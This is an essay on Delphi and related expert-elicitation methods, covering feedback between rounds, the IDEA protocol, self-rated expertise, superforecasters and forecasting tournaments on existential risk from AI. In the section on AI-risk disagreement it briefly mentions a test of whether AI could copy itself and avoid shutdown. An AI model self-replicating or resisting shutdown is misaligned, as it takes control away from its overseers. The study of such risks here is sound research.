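Gustafson and his colleagues asked in 1973 how strongly a person's height indicates that the person is male. In a version that Boje and Murnighan adapted, the average man is five feet nine inches tall and the average woman five feet four, and the task is to estimate how many of 100 people who are all five feet eight are men. The answer is about 64, or odds of 1.8 to 1. Gustafson's participants worked without contact, in Delphi groups, in nominal groups or in discussion groups whose members gave separate estimates at the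 end. Seaver (1978), in *Assessing Probability with Multiple Individuals*, reports that nominal groups came closest to the true ratios and that Delphi groups did worst. According to Boje and Murnighan, people's estimates after feedback were no better than their first ones, and sometimes worse.

The psychologist Gregory Fischer objected to the way Gustafson's team had measured error, because odds of 50 to 1 and 100 to 1 differ by a factor of two, but as probabilities they are 98% and 99%. In an experiment he reported in 1975, groups estimated the probability that a new student's grades would fall into each of four bands, given the student's sex, school grades and test scores. There was virtually no difference between separate estimates, Delphi, nominal groups and discussion. In *When oracles fail* (1981), Fischer concluded that combining several experts' forecasts is substantially better than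 relying on one expert, but that there is no evidence that the method of combining them matters much in practice.

Fischer's objection is less persuasive for rare events, where errors in the ratio matter. His own scoring rule took account of such errors because it was logarithmic, with a penalty that depended on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to whatever happened. Forecasting 1% for events that occur 10% of the time adds the same penalty under the Brier score as forecasting 41% for events that occur 50% of the time, but it adds nearly nine times as much on average under a logarithmic rule. Fischer's finding of no difference therefore did not result from a score that penalizes large ratio errors lightly, although forecasting student grades is very different from forecasting catastrophes.

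In a third experiment, which Gough published in 1975, people gave whole probability distributions for general-knowledge questions. Nominal groups did best, and Gough preferred them, but Seaver thought the differences were too small to justify that preference.

Boje and Murnighan tested 324 undergraduates on two likelihood problems and two almanac problems, in groups of 3, 7 or 11. Each person made three estimates. Delphi participants received the others' estimates and reasons, copied word for word, while nominal groups discussed their estimates and reasons around a table. In a comparison condition, people reconsidered their answers alone, and the experimenters averaged them. These averages were significantly more accurate than the nominal groups' and slightly, but not significantly, more accurate than Delphi's. Group size made no difference, and the pattern did not differ significantly between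 likelihood and almanac problems.

Confidence rose from round to round in every condition. In the Delphi and nominal groups, the estimates drifted further above the true answers as confidence rose, at least on one of Boje and Murnighan's two measures of error. Some participants tried to sway the others by mentioning an astronomy course or a job handling money in a bank. Anonymous panellists can still claim authority in their written reasons.

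### Seaver's experiment

Seaver's own study is the most informative of the five because it separates the accuracy of the group's probabilities from their confidence. Groups of four, mostly graduate students who knew one another, answered questions in five ways: with no contact, by Delphi, by reading out estimates and reasons without discussion, by the nominal group technique, and by discussing the questions until they agreed. Ten groups took part in each of two sessions, and every group used all five methods, with a different set of 20 questions for each.

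In one session, each question had two possible answers, and people chose one and stated the probability that they were right. In the other, the answer was a percentage, and people gave a probability distribution over its possible values. The Delphi groups had two chances to revise, first after seeing the four estimates without names, and then after seeing the revised estimates with any reasons members had written down.

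Seaver scored the two-answer questions with a quadratic rule. Subtracting the score from 1 and halving the result gives a Brier score. On the percentage questions, a higher score is better, and someone who treats every value as equally likely scores zero.

| Source of the group's answer | Brier score, two-answer questions | Average probability given to the correct answer | Score, percentage questions |
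|---|---|---|---|
| Average before any contact | 0.2190 | 55.2% | 0.005 |
| Average after Delphi | 0.2135 | 60.5% | −0.036 |
| Average after reading out estimates and reasons | 0.2175 | 59.4% | −0.094 |
| Average after nominal group technique | 0.2005 | 62.7% | −0.012 |
| Answer agreed in discussion | 0.2220 | 63.5% | −0.016 |

Before any contact, the average individual had a Brier score of 0.2530, marginally worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. Averaging four people's answers improved the score by 0.034, and the Delphi rounds then improved it by another 0.0055, about a sixth as much. Neither contact nor the kind of contact significantly affected the groups' scores. On the percentage questions, contact significantly lowered the scores of the averaged answers, though Seaver considered the differences trivial in size.

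Contact had a much clearer effect on confidence. On the two-answer questions it made the groups' probabilities more extreme, which helps when the group is right and hurts when it is wrong, and their calibration got worse. The percentage questions show how much this can matter for risk. Before contact, 5% of the true values fell in the outermost 2% of the averaged distributions. After contact, 16% did. Outcomes that the groups had treated as a one-in-fifty chance were happening about one time in six. (These figures combine all four kinds of contact, so they do not isolate Delphi.)

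Seaver attributed this to people treating the others' opinions as new evidence when those opinions mostly repeated what everybody already knew. Suppose four people each start from even odds and conclude that an answer is 70% likely to be correct. If each relies on separate evidence, the combined odds are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, so the group should put the probability at 97%. If all four remember the same newspaper article, it should stay at 70%. Seaver tested this explanation by combining each group's first estimates under different assumptions about how much independent information they contained. The assumption that the four opinions contained no more evidence than one produced the best scores.

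People behaved as if agreement were evidence. When all four members of a group initially picked the same answer, 58% of their revised probabilities were more extreme and only 5% were less extreme. Of the least confident members in these groups, 92% became more confident.

Seaver recommended averaging separate estimates with equal weights, which saves experts' time without any real loss of quality. He accepted that groups might refuse to do this. For a real decision, 20 participants said they would choose the nominal group technique, 19 discussion until the group agreed, one reading out estimates and reasons, and none Delphi.

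These experiments don't prove that the methods are equally good. Ten groups answering 20 questions each produce 200 group answers per method, too few to detect a small advantage. But the advantage that Rowe and Wright counted across all kinds of task does not appear when the task is to state a probability. Fischer and Seaver both found a benefit from asking several people instead of one, and a single round is enough to obtain it.

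### The defence that these were not proper Delphi studies

Supporters of Delphi reasonably reply that hardly any of these experiments tested the method as its inventors conceived it. The RAND bomb study questioned specialists for weeks and let them ask for information, whereas a typical experiment spends an afternoon asking students for facts in which none of them has any expertise. Rowe, Wright and Bolger (1991), in *Delphi: A reevaluation of research and theory*, argued that experimenters had controlled for factors such as panellists' expertise too poorly for anyone to compare their studies or generalise from them to the ideal method. Rowe and Wright repeated the point in 1999 and added that there were theoretical and empirical reasons to think an "ideal" Delphi might do better.

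Researchers disagree about how well results from almanac questions apply to forecasts. Dalkey, who had also run experiments with short-range predictions, saw very little difference in how people arrived at the two kinds of answer, but he wanted more controlled studies to confirm this. Graefe and Armstrong cite 1986 work by Wright and Ayton suggesting that findings about calibration on general-knowledge questions do not apply to forecasts.

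Delphi showed no clear superiority in three more recent experiments that allowed written reasons or comments. Boje and Murnighan passed on written reasons between rounds, Seaver's participants could write them for the final round, and Graefe and Armstrong's software circulated comments. These results therefore can't be explained by the common complaint that laboratory panels see only bare numbers between rounds, as the RAND students mostly did.

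The complaint about the participants is stronger. If each expert knows something relevant that the others don't, letting them exchange information could improve on averaging. For example, one panellist on the leaking storage tanks might have inspected their welds, while another knows that the operator is about to store a more corrosive liquid in them. Averaging their separate estimates gives each fact only partial weight, but if they read each other's reasons, both can take account of both facts. Seaver, like Graefe and Armstrong, says the results might not hold in such cases. But specialists who have read the same reports are in much the same position as Seaver's students.

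The defence that the laboratory version is not real Delphi rules out Delphi's wins in laboratory studies as well as its losses. Rowe and Wright's tally consists largely of such studies, so accepting the defence leaves almost no record of how accurate proper Delphi is.

Real applications of Delphi may not come any closer to the ideal than laboratory studies do. Rowe, Wright and Bolger distinguished between process loss, which is what a group loses through things like dominant speakers, and process gain, which is what it gains when members share what they know. They concluded that the feedback in typical applications was too inadequate to allow any process gain, and that this offset the small benefit of reducing process loss.

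### Forecasts outside the laboratory

The most favourable figures for Delphi from a real organisation come from sales forecasting at the manufacturer American Hoist and Derrick, which Basu and Schroeder described in 1977. According to McKiernan's encyclopedia entry *Delphi Method*, the Delphi forecasts for a new product's first two years were within 4–5% of actual sales, while quantitative methods were off by 10–15% and the usual unstructured forecasts by about 20%.

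These differences are large, and the forecasts came from people who knew the business and had something at stake. But results from one company are not enough to show that Delphi caused the improvement. Managers can influence sales as well as predict them, and a company whose Delphi forecasts had failed would have been less likely to describe them in a journal. McKiernan notes that many applications are confidential to the client, so the literature contains little transparent reporting of how they were run.

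Evidence on long-term forecasts is scarcer. *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods*, a thesis from Karlsruhe, reports a field experiment in which prediction markets and Delphi performed equally well on long-term forecasting problems. This result does not show whether either method was better than a plain average.

Long-range forecasting nevertheless made Delphi popular. In 1964 Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer published a RAND study that used it to forecast technological developments. Five years later Dalkey wrote that their study had given the method a very large boost, and he guessed that well over a hundred Delphi studies were finished, in progress or planned. Organisations adopted the method for long-range questions before anyone could have checked the long-range forecasts against events. Dalkey classed much of long-range forecasting as opinion "and possibly worse".

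When such forecasts do come due, they are usually checked by counting how many of the predicted developments have happened, but the resulting percentage is easy to misread. Suppose a panel gave dates for 40 inventions, all no later than 2020, and 28 existed by then. If each date was the one by which the panel thought the invention was as likely as not to exist, only about 20 should have existed, so the 70% success rate, which sounds good, means the panel was too pessimistic about the pace of progress. A panel can also raise its success rate by choosing later dates.

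The count also depends on the judge. If eight of the 28 inventions exist only as prototypes, a strict judge will count 20, and the same panel will look perfectly calibrated. Someone other than the organisers should therefore decide what counts, preferably by rules the organisers wrote down before the outcomes were known.

Even a fair count can't show whether Delphi was worth the trouble without another forecast of the same events for comparison. The panel's first-round answers always provide one. If organisers publish the first-round figures next to the final ones, readers can check, once the outcomes are known, whether the later rounds made the panel's forecasts more accurate.

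## What panellists are shown between rounds

Asking panellists the same question again does little good unless they have learned something between rounds. Organisers can show them one summary number, all the answers, the reasons behind the answers or evidence that nobody on the panel had, and some let panellists talk to each other. Richer feedback gives panellists more to learn from, but it can put more pressure on them to follow the majority. In RAND's experiments on feedback, the clearest gain came from supplying a relevant fact.

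### Medians and distributions

The simplest feedback is a median, usually with quartiles. Panellists can see how far they are from the group, which helps anyone who has misread the question or misplaced a decimal point. But they can't tell from a median who is right, and the feedback gives them a number to copy. At RAND, far more students moved their answers exactly to the nearest quartile than Dalkey would have expected from a general drift towards the median.

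Dalkey therefore suggested telling students only their percentile, the share of the group that had given a lower answer. They would still know whether their estimate was unusual but would have no number to aim for. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, tried this on 20 general-information questions. Showing percentiles worked no better than showing the median and quartiles.

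The choice of statistic can also affect the result. In the example of the leaking tanks, the first-round mean was 22% and the median was 12%. When the two swingers moved halfway to the mean, the panel's new mean was 18.4%. If the organisers had shown them the median instead and they had moved halfway to that, the new mean would have been 16.4%.

Dalkey tested the use of ranges in an experiment. One group gave low, middle and high estimates and saw the averages of those figures, while a control group gave single numbers. The first group's answers improved on 14 questions and worsened on 5, while the control group's improved on 7 and worsened on 1. But the first group mostly guessed too low, so the averages they saw happened to be closer to the truth than medians would have been. The gain may have come from this coincidence rather than from the ranges.

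A histogram of all the answers can show that the panel has split into camps, which a median hides. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were worried about it. The doubters' highest first estimate was 3% and the worried group's lowest was 4%, so the median of all 22 would have been 3.5%, a figure that nobody gave. The drawback of a histogram is that someone with an unusual opinion can see exactly how few people share it.

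### Rationales

Panellists can use their rationales to share knowledge, such as what an inspection of the storage tanks found. But if a panellist justifies a high figure only by citing thirty years in the industry, the others learn nothing about the tanks and may still defer to that panellist.

Dalkey tested whether sharing reasons makes answers more accurate. In one group, students whose second answer fell outside the middle half of the first-round answers had to explain it, and the experimenters gave the whole group a summary of the explanations before the third round. Students in a control group wrote reasons only in the third round and never saw one another's. None of the changes in either group was statistically significant, and Dalkey concluded "unequivocally" that writing and reading reasons had not improved accuracy.

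One pair of groups is too little evidence for that conclusion. The control group's median stayed the same on 15 of 20 questions between the second and third rounds, so there was little movement in a typical third round for reasons to redirect. The students were also guessing at almanac figures, so they had few facts to put in their explanations.

In a 1996 forecasting experiment by Rowe and Wright, people who read others' reasons were less inclined to change their forecasts than people who saw only statistics, but their changes tended to be improvements. Reading the reasons may have discouraged people from changing their forecasts just to be closer to the group.

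In 2011 Bolger and his co-authors reported a study in which panels forecast Australian rules football matches. Better rationales tended to accompany better forecasts, but reading the rationales hardly changed the panellists' final answers. The researchers judged the forecasts against the expectations of expert sports pundits, not the results of the matches.

Bolger and colleagues cite 2005 work by Von Swol and Sniezek in which people accepted advice much more readily when it came with reasons, and written reasons had more effect than spoken ones. But a persuasive reason can support a wrong answer. In Bolger and colleagues' own 2023 experiment, changes for the worse clearly outnumbered changes for the better on one question, and they suggest this was because the arguments on it had been more persuasive.

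### Facts that the panel lacked

In the second part of their 1970 study, Dalkey and colleagues added a relevant fact to the usual median and quartiles. Accuracy improved by a statistically significant amount, and people changed more of their answers. The researchers suggested that a new fact gives people a stronger motive to revise.

An opinion is a conclusion, often drawn from evidence that the rest of the panel already has. A new fact lets all the panellists redo their reasoning, including those near the median who would otherwise have kept their first answer. It can also correct a shared error, which exchanging opinions does not correct.

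To see why, write a panellist's first answer as *T* + *b* + *e* again, where *T* is the truth, *b* the shared bias and *e* the panellist's own error. Suppose the organisers supply a figure *F* from some record, and everyone moves a fraction *v* of the way towards it. The error of the group's mean becomes:

(1 − *v*)(*b* + *ē*) + *v*(*F* − *T*)

If the record is accurate, *F* equals *T* and the second term disappears, so the shared bias shrinks along with the random errors. For example, the panel that relied on a faulty handbook answered 13%, 15%, 17%, 35% and 55% when 10% of the tanks would leak. If the organisers find an accurate record showing 10%, and every panellist moves 40% of the way towards it, all five answers improve and the mean falls from 27% to 20.2%.

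If panellists are shown a record that covers tanks of a different design, it pulls all their estimates in the same wrong direction. The range of answers narrows by the same proportion whether a fact is helpful or misleading, so the organisers can't tell from the narrowing which it was. RAND's researchers could choose facts knowing the true answers, which nobody can do when studying a future catastrophe.

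The basic Delphi procedure doesn't require panellists to look anything up, so the organisers may have to search for evidence. This evidence can include the results of earlier forecasts. In another RAND experiment, students learned the true answer and their group's median after each question. Their individual first estimates improved over 20 questions, but the group's median showed no discernible trend. Panels on rare risks seldom get that much practice because their questions take years to resolve.

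### Who changes their mind, and whether it helps

Bolger and his co-authors call a change of opinion "virtuous" if it makes the answer more accurate. They took the idea from Dalkey's suggestion that the truth pulls people's answers towards it. Bolger and Wright argue that a group gains from revising only if people further from the truth change more than people closer to it, and generally in the right direction. That requires some willingness to change and some clue to the right answer.

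Rowe, Wright and McColl studied whether majority opinion, expertise and confidence influence changes in judgment in *Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures* (2005). Bolger and Wright found that a strong consensus can reduce accuracy when a minority opinion is valid.

If panellists' confidence reflects their status rather than their knowledge, showing confidence ratings to the panel will give the wrong people more influence over the estimates. Organisers who show these ratings therefore need reason to think that confident panellists are more accurate, such as their results on questions with known answers.

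People also tend to give their own opinion too much weight and other people's too little, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. One possible cause is that people judge new information by whether it supports the answer they already prefer, so they find fault more readily with a rationale that contradicts it. Bolger and Wright report that greater involvement and motivation reduce egocentric discounting.

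Discounting other panellists' estimates may do less damage than it seems to. If two people make independent errors, each with an average squared error of 1, averaging their estimates equally reduces the squared error to 0.5. Someone who gives their own estimate 70% of the weight and the other person's 30% still reduces it to 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. And if every panellist gives the group's mean the same weight, the mean doesn't change, whatever that weight is. Discounting hurts the panel when the least knowledgeable members discount as much as the most knowledgeable.

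Whether a change improved an estimate is harder to tell when the answer is a probability. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening, and a panellist revises an estimate of 30% to 10%. The expected Brier score improves from 0.13 to 0.09. But if the event happens, the score worsens from 0.49 to 0.81, so the revision looks like a mistake even though it was correct. The football researchers used pundits as their standard because even the best-argued forecast can turn out wrong by chance.

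### Group size and diversity of opinion

Good evidence on feedback is scarce partly because a Delphi group of ten people counts as a single observation. Bolger and colleagues calculated that an experiment comparing groups of five with groups of nine would need 60 groups of each size, or 840 people, to have a reasonable chance of detecting a moderate difference. Of the two earlier experiments on group size, one had a single group of each size and the other had at most seven.

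*The Simulated Group Response Paradigm*, published by the same team in 2020, proposes a design that needs fewer participants. The experimenter collects answers and rationales beforehand, then shows each participant a selection as though they came from fellow panellists. Each participant takes the place of a whole group, so the comparison needs 120 people, plus up to 60 to supply the answers and rationales. The design is somewhat less realistic than a real panel because nobody responds to what the participant writes.

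The team's 2023 experiment used this design to simulate groups of 7, 10, 13, 16 and 19 members. It also varied the diversity of the arguments. Some participants saw versions of a single rationale for "yes" and a single rationale for "no", while others saw three different rationales for each side. Each participant's score was the number of changes from a wrong answer to a right one, minus the number of changes from right to wrong.

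Participants changed fewer answers in groups of 10 than in groups of 7, then more again as groups grew from 13 to 19. The prediction had been that larger groups would change more minds, perhaps up to the point where there was too much to read. The effect of group size was small. It was stronger when the arguments were more diverse, but diversity did not by itself change more minds. Neither size nor diversity had a significant effect on accuracy.

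The researchers explained the curve by saying that people weigh the arguments in a small group, struggle with the volume in a medium one and simply follow the majority in a large one. But *Delphi with feedback of rationales* (Belton, Wright and colleagues, 2021) found no evidence that exchanging rationales overloads or demotivates people in groups of up to 19. Many of the same researchers worked on both papers. The overload explanation therefore remains a guess, and organisers have no good reason to keep a panel very small just to reduce how much its members have to read.

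Participants who scored higher on a test of actively open-minded thinking, which measures willingness to consider evidence against one's own views, changed their answers more often, but their accuracy did not improve significantly more than other participants' did. Open-minded people will follow bad arguments as well as good ones if they can't tell them apart.

The experiment may understate how much people change their minds in ordinary Delphi studies. Participants could only answer yes or no, so they could not move partway towards the others' views. They were also 77% confident on average before seeing any feedback, and they did not see how confident the others were. The researchers note that answers in real Delphi surveys tend to change substantially between rounds.

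### Live discussion and the IDEA protocol

A live discussion lets panellists ask each other questions, which a written summary does not. For example, one may ask what another means by "leak", or whether a reported inspection covered all the tanks. But in a discussion, loud or senior panellists can also sway the others, which Delphi's inventors wanted to avoid.

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is meant to let panellists question each other while limiting the pressure to agree. Panellists research the question and make a private estimate. They then see the group's answers without names, discuss them and make a second private estimate. The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically. According to *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used the protocol to score emerging issues, the discussion should clear up ambiguous wording but not seek consensus.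 The protocol closely resembles the nominal group technique, but with anonymous estimates and more preparation.

*Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model* describes a two-day workshop in 2019 on the spread of *Bonamia ostreae*, a parasite of oysters. The organisers split 18 experts into two groups because they considered discussion most efficient with fewer than ten people. A facilitator took each group through its anonymous answers one question at a time. Before that, all the experts had discussed the wording of the questions together, which gave them a chance to clear up misunderstandings that could have looked like disagreements about the risk.

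IDEA also changes how organisers ask for a number. Its four-step question asks for:

1. the lowest plausible value
2. the highest plausible value
3. a best estimate
4. the panellist's confidence that the true value lies between the first two.

Starting with the extremes makes people consider how far off they could be before they give a best estimate. In the fourth step they say how sure they are of the range they chose, because people asked for a 90% range usually make it too narrow.

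Organisers can then convert everyone's range to the same level of confidence. Suppose a panellist estimates that 12% of the tanks will leak, gives a range of 8% to 20%, and is 60% sure that the range contains the true figure. To get a 90% range, organisers multiply the distance from the best estimate to each end by 90/60, which gives 6% to 24%. This conveniently assumes that uncertainty grows in proportion to the stated confidence, which may not be true. When panellists estimate the probability of a single event, as risk panels do, organisers generally use a three-step version without the confidence question. That version offers less protection against overconfidence.

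The protocol has a promising record. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018), 76 participants in eight groups estimated 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. The groups' combined estimates were almost always more accurate than those of individuals, and both improved in the second round. Averaging largely explains the groups' advantage. The improvement between rounds is evidence that discussion helps, but the study had no group that revised its estimates after seeing only statistics, so it can't show that discussion caused the improvement.

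The horizon scan also reports that IDEA performed well against prediction markets in early studies. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, written by the protocol's developers, reports that IDEA has helped groups predict accurately which research findings will replicate. Replication is a useful test because the answers arrive within a reasonable time, but panellists can inspect the original paper's methods and statistics. There may be no comparable document for an unprecedented risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless adopts IDEA for estimating risks from AI.

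### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

Rosenberg and colleagues gave their participants far richer feedback than an ordinary Delphi panel receives. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, participants read background material, argued on an online forum and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks, with sceptics talking to worried participants. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, people chosen for their outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI.

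Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered human extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | First median | Final median | First mean | Final mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the two groups' medians shrank from about 25 percentage points to 20, and nearly all of the narrowing came from the worried group. Six of its members lowered their estimates and none raised them. The sceptics did not clearly move in either direction. Their median rose slightly while their mean fell, and five raised their estimates while four lowered them, not counting one increase that only corrected a typing error.

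Even the worried group's change had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Three of the six who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arrived. The study had no comparison group that only followed the news for eight weeks, so the effect of the debate could be even smaller than the changes in the table.

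Participants could summarise the other side's arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys, so misunderstanding does not explain the lack of movement. The camps differed in what they counted as good evidence. Sceptics tended to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps and to assume that the world changes slowly, while the worried participants thought that the arrival of a more intelligent species had often been disastrous for others. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of podcast interviews about AI, likewise traces such disputes mainly to different forecasts and ideas about cause and effect, not to moral differences.

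The two camps therefore looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and were expected to shift their estimates the most. One of the best was whether an evaluation group such as METR would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. A positive finding would make sceptics more worried, and a negative one would reassure the other camp. Yet for a typical pair from opposite camps, the answer was expected to close only 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. Each group also said it would learn a lot from whether its own peers changed their minds.

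The organisers chose panellists for their strong disagreement, so a panel with milder opinions might have moved more. But an earlier, larger tournament on threats to humanity, which ran from June to October 2022, had a similar result. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.13%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

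Scientists who have worked on joint studies with their critics report more changes of belief. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said someone had updated their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. Unlike people arguing about the year 2100, those scientists usually had new experimental results to discuss.

### The facilitator's influence

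Rosenberg's team also shows how much the organisers of an exchange decide. Participants and organisers suggested about 250 possible cruxes. Every two weeks the organisers picked roughly 11 to turn into forecasting questions, 33 in all, and only four received longer treatment. Moderators started forum threads on the disagreements they considered important and stepped in when exchanges became hostile. Somebody has to do this work, but a different team might have chosen different questions and found a better crux.

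The reading was also one-sided. The organisers asked the sceptics to prepare by reading material on the dangers of AI that staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder, had recommended. Most sceptics also attended question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk. Even so, their median estimate rose by only 0.02 percentage points. Less experienced panellists might have taken the choice of reading as a hint about the right answer.

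Background material can influence people through its numbers as well as its arguments. In the 2022 tournament, participants could consult a list of seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%. Anyone without a firm opinion could easily have started from that figure. The estimates were genuine and relevant, but if the people who made them had relied on one another, the list overstated the independent support for 5%.

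The false histogram shown to the transport panel shifted its priorities, and false statistics can shift factual answers too. In the 1970s, an experimenter ran a Delphi exercise on factual statements with two groups of 30 US Air Force officers and falsified the statistics for half of the statements in each group. The false figures were very effective at steering the officers towards the values the experimenter wanted, and extra rounds strengthened the effect. Real organisers are unlikely to invent a median, but they must condense panellists' written reasons, and there is no neutral way to do that. If 30 panellists argue that a disaster is unlikely and ten argue the opposite, a digest with one paragraph for each side makes the panel look evenly divided, but if the digest includes the numbers, the ten can see that they are outnumbered three to one.

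## Subject knowledge and forecasting skill on the panel

Feedback between rounds can include only what the panellists know or what the organisers find, so organisers recruit people who know the subject. But panellists also need skill in turning that knowledge into probabilities, and a panel can be strong in one and weak in the other.

### Ranking risks and putting numbers on them

Suppose a company owns equal numbers of four types of storage tank. An engineer ranks the types correctly by their chance of leaking within a year but states every probability five times too high. An outsider can't tell the types apart and knows only that 4.5% of all the tanks leak each year.

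| Tank type | True probability | Engineer | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 5% | 4.5% |
| B | 2% | 10% | 4.5% |
| C | 5% | 25% | 4.5% |
| D | 10% | 50% | 4.5% |
| Expected Brier score | 0.0418 | 0.0938 | 0.0430 |

The outsider's penalty is less than half the engineer's and only slightly above the best possible. But if the company can afford to replace only one type of tank, it should ask the engineer which type to replace.

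If an engineer overstates every probability fivefold, organisers can correct the estimates by dividing them by five. To discover the error, they need a record of the engineer's past estimates and what actually happened. Specialists in rare catastrophes seldom have such a record, so a panel of them may rank the dangers correctly while giving probabilities that are all far too high or too low.

### What self-rated expertise is worth

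Many Delphi studies ask panellists how much they know. In the 2025 survey of AI risks, people estimated harm only for risks they said they knew about.

In several of the RAND experiments of 1968, students rated their confidence or competence on each answer, usually from 1 to 5. Dalkey expected the students who rated themselves highest to be more accurate than the whole group, but they were not in any of the experiments. The correlation between a student's rating and accuracy ranged from 0.07 in one group to 0.65 in another, so an organiser could not have known in advance whether the ratings would indicate accuracy.

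The average rating for a question was much more useful. Separate groups that answered the same 20 questions gave them similar average ratings, with a mean correlation of 0.81, and the groups' errors were smaller on questions with higher ratings. One likely reason is that a single person's rating reflects both knowledge and self-assurance. Averaging evens out differences in self-assurance and leaves a measure of how hard the question is.

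The ratings were more informative when Dalkey combined them with the spread of answers. When answers were close together, the group's median typically missed the truth by a factor of about 1.15 if the average rating was at least 3, and by a factor of about 1.9 if it was between 2.5 and 3. The pattern did not hold for the most scattered answers, which Dalkey attributed to the small number of cases. Organisers can therefore use ratings to mark the weaker estimates in a report, although panellists who share a mistake may also all be confident in it.

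Later studies restored some support for selecting experts. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran reported in 1970 that a subgroup with higher self-ratings was more accurate, provided that both subgroups were reasonably large and their ratings differed substantially. But in a chapter of *The Delphi Method: Techniques and Applications*, Klaus Brockhoff tested bank employees on financial questions and found no general link between self-rated expertise and performance. In 1983, Jean-Claude Larréché and Reza Moinpour found that picking experts for a marketing task by an external measure of expertise improved the estimates, but picking them by their own confidence did not.

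Credentials can also be a poor guide to estimating skill. Dalkey expected science students to estimate better than humanities students but reported the reverse. His figures support this only for men; among women, humanities students had the lowest average score of any subject group.

Dalkey concluded that including less knowledgeable people is "no great loss", because they are more likely to improve between rounds and may hold some information that the best-informed member lacks. Early RAND studies of short-term predictions had found that background knowledge had a small but significant effect on individuals, but most of this effect disappeared once the researchers combined the predictions. Both findings depend on the less knowledgeable members making different mistakes from one another.

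### How forecasting tournaments measure skill

A forecasting tournament measures forecasting skill directly. Participants estimate the probabilities of hundreds of near-term events, and the organisers score the estimates once the outcomes are known. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran the best-known tournament from 2011 to 2015. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project.

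The term "superforecaster" comes from that project. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to qualify, neither of which tests knowledge of any subject. Most superforecasters were in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of the IARPA tournament. The company Good Judgment Inc. later added people with outstanding records on its public forecasting site.

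Some people in the top 2% in a single year got there by luck, so the test of skill is whether they stay accurate. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner put the correlation between forecasters' accuracy in one year and the next at about 0.65. With that correlation, people who were two standard deviations better than average one year would, on average, be 1.3 standard deviations better the next. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from year to year, far more than expected by chance.

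Talent does not explain all of that persistence, because the project also put superforecasters into elite teams. Even ordinary teams were 23% more accurate than people working alone, according to Tetlock and Gardner. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that a training module of less than an hour, covering base rates, averaging and common biases, improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% in each of the four years. Organisers of Delphi studies could offer this training before the first round.

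Software can now supply some of this skill. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares ten professional forecasters from the forecasting site Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. The professionals' lead had been 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. By the summer of 2026 it was 0.26, too small to be statistically significant, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports a similar result from another test, ForecastBench, on which AI agents had become statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters by July. (He works with a company that makes such agents.)

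These tests cover only short-range forecasting. Superforecasters were identified mainly by their accuracy on political and economic questions that resolved within about a year, and nobody knows how much of their advantage remains in forecasts for 2100.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, compared subject knowledge with forecasting skill in the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (A summary by Rose Hadshar and the institute reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but its own tables include answers from 88 superforecasters.) Some experts specialised in AI, biological, nuclear or climate risks, and others studied existential risk in general.

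The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of experts or superforecasters, then joined mixed teams, and finally saw another team's arguments. They could update their forecasts throughout. Unlike panelists in a classical Delphi study, they argued directly with their teammates instead of receiving a controlled summary, and they could win money for accurate forecasts and persuasive rationales.

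The organisers could easily pay participants for accuracy on questions that resolved in 2024, but not on those that resolve in 2100. For the distant questions, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will forecast. They hoped that people who understand others' reasoning also forecast well. Hadshar cites evidence that these two skills are correlated on short-range questions, but no one has been able to check this on long-range ones.

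By the end, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The two groups differed most, in percentage points, on the risk from AI.

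| AI catastrophe by | Median AI expert | Median superforecaster | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% | 35 |
| 2050 | 5% | 0.73% | 7 |
| 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |

The ratio is largest for 2030, where both figures are below half a percent and a Brier score would hardly distinguish between them.

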